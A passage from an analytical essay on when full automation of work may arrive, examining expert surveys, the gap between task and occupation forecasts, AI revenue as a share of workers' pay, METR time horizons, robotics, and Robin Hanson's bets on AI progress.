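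Real answers resemble this example. When Adamczewski plotted the chances that respondents gave to full automation by 2080 and by 2100, he found one cluster near zero and another near certainty, so a single date in the middle describes neither group. The late group is a minority. Among respondents who were given fixed probabilities and asked for the number of years, about 15 per cent said that full automation would not reach a 50 per cent chance for at least 200 years. Some AI researchers therefore share Hanson's view, though the typical answer in that format was 70 years.

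Averaging the years themselves would be worse. A few people gave enormous numbers, so the mean answer for when full automation would have a 50% chance of happening was 784,000 years.

The shape of the fitted curve matters much less. The original curves can match only two of a person's three answers exactly, and some fit the third badly. One respondent gave a 90 per cent chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98 per cent. When Adamczewski replaced these curves with ones that pass through all three points, the combined dates hardly changed. He has "very low" confidence that taking the median is better than taking the mean.

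He gets his combined date of 2073 by treating the questions about tasks and occupations as two wordings of one question. Pooling the answers is a sensible way to deal with their inconsistency if both questions refer to the same event. But if full automation comes decades after HLMI, 2073 is not the date of either one.

The experts behind the combined forecast also disagree widely. A quarter of them put the chance of automation by 2048 below 1 per cent, and another quarter put it above 60 per cent. Researchers seem not to realise how much they disagree, since only 10 per cent of those Grace and colleagues asked thought they disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would arrive.

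### Why jobs get later dates than tasks

The gap between HLMI and full automation appears in the raw answers, so curve fitting can't explain it. The table shows the median answers from respondents who were given fixed probabilities in 2023.

| Chance | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 years | 40 years |
| 50% | 20 years | 70 years |
| 90% | 50 years | 100 years |

AI Impacts randomly assigned people to one of the two questions, with 1,714 in one group and 774 in the other. With groups that large, chance is very unlikely to produce a gap of this size even once, and a gap of more than fifty years has appeared in all four surveys.

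Wars and other disasters, which only the question about tasks told people to ignore, probably don't explain why the answers about occupations gave later dates. In the table, the typical chance of HLMI within 20 years is 50 per cent, while the typical chance of full automation is still below 10 per cent at that point and takes another two decades to reach it. For disasters to account for that difference, respondents would have to think it more than 80 per cent likely that one would halt progress within 20 years. Few people who believed that would name a year by which full automation was 90 per cent likely.

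Respondents' answers about which jobs would be automated last seem to count against a third explanation for the gap, that people think of physical work only when a question mentions jobs. If that were the reason, many would presumably have named electricians or plumbers. The most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77. Healthcare, which does involve much manual skill, came third with 56, ahead of management and the arts.

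These answers raise doubts about the later date. Many respondents expected work much like their own to be automated last, yet AI now writes most of Anthropic's code. Programmers may still be among the last workers to be fully replaced by machines, but a forecast that assumed they would be the very last should probably be earlier now than it was in 2023.

Adoption is harder to rule out, because some respondents may have ignored the instruction to consider only feasibility. In the table, the dates for occupations are 35 to 50 years later than those for tasks at every level of probability. We would see roughly that gap if respondents estimated when machines would be capable, then added a few decades for employers to install them.

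The definitions could also justify some of the delay. As with the surgeon, machines might master every narrow task in a job before any machine could do the whole job. But half a century seems a long time for that last step, particularly for respondents who expect AI research to be among the tasks already mastered.

The remaining explanation is that thinking about particular jobs changes people's minds. Someone who considers "every task" may picture typical tasks and forget the hardest. After answering questions about particular jobs, the same person is thinking of the hardest ones. This fits Hanson's remark that people neglect obstacles when they think about AI in general. AI Impacts could test this explanation by asking the same questions about jobs before the question about HLMI.

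The forecast depends on which of the last two explanations is right. If questions about jobs remind people of real obstacles, 2098 is the more considered answer and 2042 is too early. If people are instead adding time for adoption, 2042 is closer to when they really think full automation will be feasible, and 2098 is closer to a date for its adoption. Both may be happening at once, and we can't separate their effects using the published answers.

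### Whether progress would leap

The surveys also bear on the coincidence claim, because AI Impacts asked what would happen after HLMI. In 2016, the median respondent gave a 20 per cent chance that technological progress would rise dramatically within two years of HLMI and an 80 per cent chance within thirty, which would put even odds at about a decade. If a singularity means a break in the pace of technical progress, most respondents expected one, but not immediately after HLMI.

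Whether the leap in progress comes before or after full automation depends on the same puzzling gap. If HLMI and full automation are one milestone, the leap comes about ten years after it, and someone who expects a wait of two centuries could reasonably call that a single event. But if both 2016 dates are taken at face value, the singularity comes decades before full automation: HLMI arrives in 2061, the leap has probably happened by 2091, and full automation follows in 2138.

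An intelligence explosion would require machines to take over AI research early, but the 2023 respondents did not expect this. They thought AI would be able to research and write a high-quality machine learning paper in 19 years, by 2042, and that a machine would be able to install the electrical wiring in a new house two years sooner. People who expect an intelligence explosion soon usually assume that research will be automated well before wiring.

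The respondents also doubted that researchers' effort was the main driver of AI progress. Grace and colleagues asked how much slower progress would have been over the previous decade if various inputs had been halved. Respondents thought progress would have suffered most if the price of computing had fallen half as fast, and least if researchers' effort or progress in algorithms had been halved. If they are right, a large number of artificial researchers working on a fixed stock of chips would achieve less than Chan and colleagues' central estimates imply. This evidence is weak, though, because unexpectedly many people answered 0 or 100 per cent, and Grace and colleagues suspect that some had misunderstood the question.

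Opinion may have changed since. The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian press report. The poll covered recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps create a better version of itself and the process continues with little human involvement. About 26 per cent said this already existed, 21 per cent expected it within two years, 35 per cent thought it would take three to 25 years, and 3 per cent said it would never happen.

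Slightly fewer, 22 per cent, thought that there was already artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined in the poll as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Only 6 per cent thought that superintelligence already existed. So some researchers believe that the feedback loop has begun but has not produced minds far better than ours. The sample is small, however, and the difference between 26 and 22 per cent is four people. The poll also had no question on whether the feedback is strong enough to cause an explosion.

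Fifty-two per cent of respondents said that AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough, but two thirds thought that it already existed or would arrive within five years. Some must therefore expect the breakthrough very soon. Hanson thinks progress comes from many small advances, so he would doubt both that AGI depends on one breakthrough and that the breakthrough is so close.

### A more cautious panel

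Some groups of experts give later dates. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of AI scientists, economists, industry leaders, policy researchers and people with strong forecasting records. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median date for AGI of 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the superforecasters.

The institute sets a high bar for AGI, which must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. But this definition excludes plumbing and most nursing, so AGI could arrive in 2050 with full automation still a long way off.

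The dates also assume that most of the panel will agree, at some point before 2100, that AGI exists. The median expert gave this an 80 per cent chance. Since 2050 is the midpoint only if this happens, the panel's answers imply about a 40 per cent chance (half of 80) of AGI by 2050, and even odds some years later. Reporting 2050 simply as the experts' date would overstate their confidence.

These experts are more cautious than AI Impacts' respondents, who gave an earlier date more than a year before, even though their date was for machines that could also do physical tasks. According to Portfolio, the public expected less progress than the experts in 71 per cent of the institute's forecasts. For example, the experts thought generative AI would assist with 18 per cent of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median estimate was 10 per cent. But the median expert expected much less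 progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do.

The two sets of dates differ partly because the institute's panel includes economists and professional forecasters. They may know more than AI researchers about how slowly technology spreads or how often bold predictions fail, though AI researchers know more about the technology itself. Neither group has an established record of forecasting fifty years ahead.

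### How good the forecasts have been

Nobody can yet check a forecast of full automation, but researchers' shorter-term forecasts have recently been too slow. AI researchers were among the groups that had expected too little progress over the eighteen months that Todd examined. A Stanford-led study panel similarly found that few people had predicted, even five years earlier, where AI would be in 2026, according to Smith in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*.

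The 2023 respondents expected AI to take 22 years, until 2045, to prove theorems fit for today's top mathematics journals, and 27 years to solve famous open problems such as the Clay Institute's million-dollar problems. According to Pachocki, an OpenAI model was answering long-standing mathematical questions in quick succession by 2026. If the proofs survive review, the first forecast was almost two decades too late.

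Progress in physical work has not been as surprising. The same respondents expected a machine to be able to wire a new house by 2040. Lee describes humanoid prototypes that need repairs after a few days, which gives little reason to expect this sooner. Full automation requires machines to do both kinds of work, so its date depends on the slower one. A two-decade error about mathematics is therefore weak evidence about when the last manual job will be automated, unless better AI also speeds up the development of robots.

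If forecasters used all the evidence they had, they would be about as likely to move their dates later as earlier. All three revisions to the HLMI date have moved it earlier, which suggests that researchers have been slow to adjust and that 2042 may still be somewhat late. But three revisions are few, and two of them covered only one or two years. The date for full automation moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022 and then 66 years earlier, so it has no long trend to extrapolate.

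Grace herself sees "little reason to think these forecasts are highly reliable" and recommends treating them as rough estimates. The 2023 respondents gave a 10 per cent chance of HLMI by 2027, which will allow a partial check. If 2027 passes without HLMI, that will not show the forecast was wrong, because the respondents gave that outcome a 90 per cent chance.

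## What the record of automation shows

The multi-century view assumes that automation has been steady for decades and will stay that way. The broadest study of American jobs found no acceleration up to 2019, and an update found little change in the next five years. Since then, AI companies' revenue has multiplied and their systems can now complete much longer tasks, though the effects on total employment and output are still hard to see. AI revenue is about a quarter of a cent for every dollar that workers earn. The multi-century view can be right only if AI's recent growth slows drastically.

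### American jobs from 1999 to 2019

For a long time Hanson had no good measure of the pace of automation. In *How To Survive a Robot Uprising*, his review of Ford's book, Hanson (2015) asked for a record of how quickly automation had displaced jobs in the past. He wrote that an unusually high and rising rate would be "an omen worth noticing". He later helped build something close to such a record in the study behind his colonisation post.

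In *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis*, Scholl and Hanson (2019) used 1,505 expert reports on how automated jobs were, covering 832 kinds of job between 1999 and 2019. The reports came from the Occupational Information Network, a US government database that describes occupations. They reasoned that if a new kind of technology had started a revolution, automation would be rising faster than before and affecting different kinds of jobs. They also checked whether pay and employment changed in jobs that became more automated.

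They found no sign of a revolution. The average level of reported automation did not change significantly. Twenty-five features of jobs explained about 55 per cent of the variation in automation, and the same features mattered at the end of the period as at the beginning. The best predictor was whether the speed of equipment sets the pace of work. Another was the importance of repeating the same tasks. Both are more typical of factory machinery, such as that in a bottling plant, than of anything machine learning had made possible. Pay, employment and two sets of expert judgements about which jobs were vulnerable to automation explained only about 15 per cent of the variation, and added little to what the 25 features explained.

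Jobs that became more automated did not, on average, change in pay or employment. *Automation*, Hanson's post about the working paper, mentions six statistical terms that could have shown a link between automation and either outcome. Only one was significant, and it suggested that employment rises with automation. Scholl and Hanson concluded that workers have "little to fear" if a revolution does come. Their data can't support that, because the effects of small changes in familiar technology are a poor guide to those of machines that can do most of a job.

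#### What the study can and cannot show

The flat average is hard to take literally. It would mean that American jobs became no more automated during two decades in which shops installed self-service tills and banks moved online. It also conflicts with Jones and Tonetti's estimate that machines' share of tasks rose over the same years. Scholl and Hanson's explanation is that the experts' standards may have drifted. An expert in 1999 might have called a travel agent's job highly automated because it involved a booking computer, while an expert in 2019 would have taken the computer for granted. Hanson accepts in his post that if standards did drift, automation "may have increased greatly".

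The study is therefore weak evidence about the pace of automation. It is better evidence about which jobs were affected, because a general drift in standards would lower the ratings of all jobs without much changing the differences between them.

The data are also sparse. There are 1,505 reports for 832 jobs, an average of fewer than two per job, so at most 673 reports can be compared with an earlier one on the same job. A speaker on *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), a podcast with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, said the database was rarely updated and "super low quality". If entries are out of date, any acceleration would show up late.

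Language models reached ordinary offices only after 2019. In May 2025, Hanson added a note to *No Recent Automation Revolution*, his post on the published version of the paper, saying that Scholl had added five more years of data and found little difference. That extends the result to about 2024, when ChatGPT was in its second year and Anthropic had not yet released its first coding agent. The study is therefore a fair answer to people who said in 2013 that an automation revolution had begun, but it has almost no bearing on whether one began in 2025.

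The kinds of jobs at risk do seem to have changed. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares two estimates, made ten years apart, of which occupations machines could take over. In the older estimate, the more exposed jobs tended to be ones people found less satisfying and less meaningful. That relationship has disappeared in the newer estimate, which covers language models. Both estimates concern what machines could do, whereas Scholl and Hanson were looking for a shift of this kind in work that machines had already taken over.

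### Faster in some places than others

Automation can be faster in one part of the economy even when its overall pace is steady. Aaronson and Phelan (2020), in *The Evolution of Technological Substitution in Low-Wage Labor Markets*, used increases in the minimum wage as a test, since employers who have to pay more for routine work will automate it if the technology is ready. They found that the automation of low-wage jobs accelerated after the financial crisis and spread to more kinds of mental and manual work. Demand for jobs that involve dealing with people rose at the same time. Graetz (2020), in *Labor Demand in the Past, Present, and Future*, covers a much longer period and presents evidence that automation has outpaced the creation of new tasks in recent decades.

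The finding that automation does not affect pay or employment may also come from averaging large effects in opposite directions. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) compares two kinds of clerk whose routine tasks computers took over. Accounting clerks' wages rose by 39 per cent while their numbers fell by 32 per cent, because the remaining work was more specialised. Inventory clerks' wages fell by 13 per cent while their numbers grew by 175 per cent, because more people could now do the job.

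Some studies do find that automation is linked, on average, to changes in pay or employment. *The Potential Impact of AI Innovations on U.S. Occupations* (2023) reports that exposure to robots or software was associated with changes in both between 1980 and 2010, even after allowing for the rise in workers' education. *Beliefs about Bots* (2025) cites German research in which the most automatable occupations tended to grow more slowly, though some still grew. Hanson allows for effects in narrow categories, such as jobs that use robots.

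Job titles can also stay the same while the work changes. *Within Occupation Changes Dominate Changes in What Workers Do* (Freeman, Ganguli and Handel, 2020) found that most of the change in American work between 2005 and 2015 took place inside occupations. A bookkeeper who now checks a program's entries instead of making her own still counts as a bookkeeper.

Automation in America has been steady only as a rough average. Jones and Tonetti's estimates of machines' share of tasks do look steady, but they come from a language model's judgements. None of this shows that full automation is near.

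### The share of pay that goes to AI

Hanson prefers to measure automation by AI's share of pay, which doesn't rely on expert ratings. He told Return that human workers earn far more than machines, machines far more than computers, and computers far more than AI. He said the time to worry would come when AI's share was high, and that it had long been very low and was rising very slowly.

It is still very low, but it no longer rises slowly. Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026, when it applied to sell shares to the public, and updated them on 2 November. The table combines quarterly figures from ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa con los resultados* (2026), a Paraguayan press report, with annual and half-year totals from Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026). The figures for the fourth quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026 come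 from subtracting the other quarters from those totals.

| Quarter | Anthropic's revenue | Doubling time since the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | $1.4 billion | – |
| October–December 2025 | $2.0 billion | 5.3 months |
| January–March 2026 | $4.7 billion | 2.5 months |
| April–June 2026 | $11.6 billion | 2.3 months |
| July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | 5.4 months |

At the latest quarter's rate, revenue is $68 billion a year. OpenAI publishes no comparable accounts, but Axios reported in September, citing unnamed sources, that its annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion. Together the two companies take in about $138 billion a year. Workers receive roughly half of the world's output of nearly $120 trillion, so this revenue is about 0.23 per cent of the $60 trillion they earn.

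Hanson did not say how high a share would be worrying. Suppose the threshold is half of what workers earn, or $30 trillion at today's level. Revenue would have to double 7.8 times to get there. Workers' earnings are growing too, at perhaps 3 per cent a year after inflation, which amounts to 0.043 doublings a year. If AI revenue doubles every *D* years, the wait in years is therefore

7.8 / (1/*D* − 0.043).

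| AI revenue doubles every | Year it reaches half of workers' earnings |
|---|---|
| 3.3 months (Anthropic's pace over the past year) | 2028 |
| 6 months | 2030 |
| 1 year | 2034 |
| 2 years | 2043 |
| 5 years | 2076 |
| 10 years | 2162 |
| 15 years | about 2350 |

The same measure gives dates more than three centuries apart, and the current share explains little of that gap. In *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, a podcast interview with Erdil and Besiroglu, one of them remarks that extrapolating from the tiny share of the economy that AI has automated, as Hanson likes to do, suggests full automation will take centuries. This is true if the extrapolation is a straight line. The two companies' combined annualized revenue rose by about $110 billion in the nine months after the end of 2025. If it kept rising by the same amount every nine months, it would take about two hundred years to reach half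 of workers' earnings.

Anthropic's revenue grew by 47 per cent in its latest quarter. Revenue can't keep doubling every few months for long, and the company warns investors that its growth may slow. But for the wait to last a century, growth would have to average less than 9 per cent a year from now on, and for it to last three centuries, less than 5 per cent.

Falling prices could cause a slowdown that large, just as they have kept information technology to a few per cent of American output. AI revenue would reach 2 per cent of today's world output after about four more doublings. If it then grew no faster than the rest of the economy, Hanson's measure would stay low indefinitely, even if machines were doing more work every year at ever lower prices.

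#### How revenue misleads

When AI is cheaper than human labour, its revenue understates how much work it does. If AI does a job for a tenth of the wage, $138 billion of revenue represents work that people would be paid nearly $1.4 trillion to do, and that figure needs only 4.4 doublings to reach half of all earnings. The two companies' revenue also leaves out their competitors, free downloadable models, and AI that companies such as Google and Meta build for their own use.

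Revenue may also overstate it. A programmer who uses a coding agent still draws a salary, and the agent writes some software that nobody would have paid a person to write. Much of the revenue also goes to the owners of computers. Mint reports that Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs rose by $14.4 billion, or 329 per cent, in the first nine months of 2026. That implies a total of nearly $19 billion, more than half the company's revenue over the same months. Hanson ranks payments for computers separately from payments for AI, so on his terms the AI share could be less than half as large as it looks.

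An error of a factor of ten in either direction moves the threshold by 3.3 doublings, which take less than two years if revenue doubles every six months and about 33 years if it doubles every ten years. Changing the group of workers matters less. The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that knowledge workers accounted for more than $40 trillion of economic value in 2025. Anthropic has an interest in making its market look large, but using its figure instead of $60 trillion lowers the threshold by little more than half a doubling.

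If that estimate is even roughly right, AI could also earn half of what workers earn without replacing any plumbers. The pay share is a better guide to when AI will transform the economy than to when full automation will arrive.

### Longer tasks, modest effects

AI systems' abilities have grown about as fast as the revenue. METR measures them by time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled person if the model has a 50% chance of completing it. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. By May 2026 it had reached at least 16 hours, for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The time horizon thus doubled about eight times in three years, or once every four to five months.

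A working year is about 2,000 hours, or seven doublings beyond 16 hours. If the length of task a model can complete doubles every four months, it would reach a working year in 2028. This projection is shaky because METR has too few tasks longer than 16 hours to measure performance on them reliably. In March it also corrected its method, which lowered recent values by up to a fifth. The tasks are mostly software problems that a computer can mark, and the measure requires a success rate of only 50%, which is too low for most jobs.

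Paid freelance work is a closer test of automation. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI launched in October 2025, tests AI agents on real projects, and people judge whether a client would accept the results. At the launch, the best agent succeeded on fewer than 3 per cent of the projects. The blogger Zvi reports in *AI #175* that the score rose sharply with Fable, an Anthropic model released in 2026. After a steep rise from so low a base, agents may still fail most projects, but the rise weakens the argument that progress on neatly defined tests never carries over to paid work.

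AI's abilities and its effects are easiest to compare in programming. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. Releases would rise by about that much if writing code took a little over a third of the work of producing a release, AI made that part 2.8 times as fast, and nothing else changed. Testing, design and deciding what to build would then limit the number of releases. The economists also found no matching rise in downloads, which suggests a further limit, because people may not want much more software than they already have.

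Few companies use AI deeply. In US Census Bureau surveys, the share of firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026. Large firms are further ahead. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent.

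According to Outlook India's *Anthropic's IPO Reality Check* (2026), more than half of the 500 largest American companies each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September. That is about what such a company spends on one office worker. A better sign of deepening use is Anthropic's claim, reported by The Tribune, that existing customers now spend about nine times as much as before.

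Young workers may be feeling the first effects of AI. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, economists who study American payroll data, found in August 2026 that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement. Both findings could be early signs of the same process, because a firm can stop hiring beginners long before it dismisses anyone, and total employment would barely change at first. The gap is far larger than anything Scholl and Hanson found, though it concerns a small group in a few occupations.

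*My AI Opinions* defines the "diffusion gap" as the time between the first AI that could do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs and the year in which AI actually does half of them. If the gap is long, full automation in the survey sense could still come early despite these weak effects, but any jump in growth would come later. The effects may also be weak because the tests exaggerate what AI can do, and the coding data suggest that both explanations are partly right.

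### Robots and manual work

There is no equivalent of METR's series for manual work. A cruder guide is the number of robots in use, which is small. Epoch AI's figure is 570,000 robotic arms a year. If each lasts ten years, fewer than six million are in use, or about one for every 600 workers worldwide. Manufacturers made too few humanoid robots in 2025 to staff a single large industry, even if each could do a person's job.

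Machines can still save a great deal of manual labour without looking like workers. Zvi mentions a forest-replanting drone that lets two people cover 50 hectares a day, 25 times as much as people working by hand. If that holds in ordinary use, the drone cuts the labour per hectare by 96 per cent. It works outdoors on rough ground, where robots usually fail. But the work still needs those two people, and the drone can't prune a tree or repair a fence. Aaronson and Phelan found the same kind of progress in low-paid manual jobs, where employers automated the routine parts.

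AI companies' revenue has so far come mostly from work on computers, while the Tribune lists robotics among the applications Anthropic intends to explore. The growth in AI's share of pay is therefore evidence about office work. It would apply to manual work only if better software soon made robots useful.

This is the best recent evidence for the multi-century view. Little happened in 2025 or 2026 to change the mind of someone who expected the last physical jobs to take a century or more to automate. But Cotra expects very capable software to speed up the design of robots, and someone who holds the multi-century view would have to explain why it would not.

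### Hanson's bets

In the 2015 review, Hanson reported two bets he had made as a sceptic, both running until 2025. He bet $1,200 at odds of 12 to 1 that labour's share of American income, as measured by the Bureau of Labor Statistics, would not fall below 40 per cent. He also bet $1,000 at 20 to 1 that computers and electronic hardware would not exceed 5 per cent of American output. The bureau's main measure of labour's share was still above 50 per cent in 2025, so he should have won the first bet. Because both bets were against an upheaval within ten years, winning them is evidence against Ford's warning, but people who expected full automation in 2045 could have made the same bets.

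Hanson made his boldest offer in his July 2016 review of Chace's *The Economic Singularity*. Chace had quoted Geoffrey Hinton's prediction, from May 2015, that machines would show common sense within a decade. Hanson offered $5,000 against $100 that AI would not have "full human level common sense" within ten years, by 23 July 2026. Lemire (2016), a computer scientist who wrote about Chace's book the same week as Hanson, explained that machines need what we intuitively call common sense to replace people at most jobs.

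Chace accepted. *common-sense, Einstein* names the judge as David Wood, who chaired the discussion group London Futurists. At these odds, the bet is worth making only for someone who puts the chance of losing below 1 in 51, or just under 2 per cent. Chace says Hanson saw no chance of losing.

The deadline has now passed, and the result depends on which wording Wood applies. Chace writes that he and Hanson chose a judge instead of negotiating a precise definition. He describes common sense as a mental model of the world that lets you predict the results of an action, and says it falls far short of general intelligence. His example, from Murray Shanahan, is a chair thrown from a stage into an audience. People know that the audience would throw up their hands, and that the chair would probably cause some damage and certainly some upset. Current language models can easily describe all of this,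 so Chace should win on his own description.

Hanson's offer specified *full human level*, which is much stricter. OpenAI's agents still fail at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers give them, and no robot handles an unfamiliar kitchen as well as a ten-year-old. Hanson has a good case on that wording, but because it is so strict, a verdict for him would not show that AI had progressed as slowly as he expected in 2016. A verdict for Chace would be more informative, because Hanson had treated that outcome as nearly impossible. However, it would concern what machines understand, not what employers pay to have them do.

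*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) describes a more recent bet with clearer terms, made in August, on whether American output per person will rise by at least 15 per cent within a single year by the end of 2033. Growth is measured from the previous peak, so recovery from a recession doesn't count. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that output will rise this much, and the economist Benjamin Moll and one other person staked $240,000 that it won't. At these stakes, MacAskill's side would profit on average only if the chance of such growth is above 20 per cent.

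Growth of 15 per cent is half the rate that counts as explosive, but far above any in American peacetime history. If MacAskill's side wins while people still do most of the world's manual work, growth will have jumped well before full automation, and the claim that the two coincide will look wrong.
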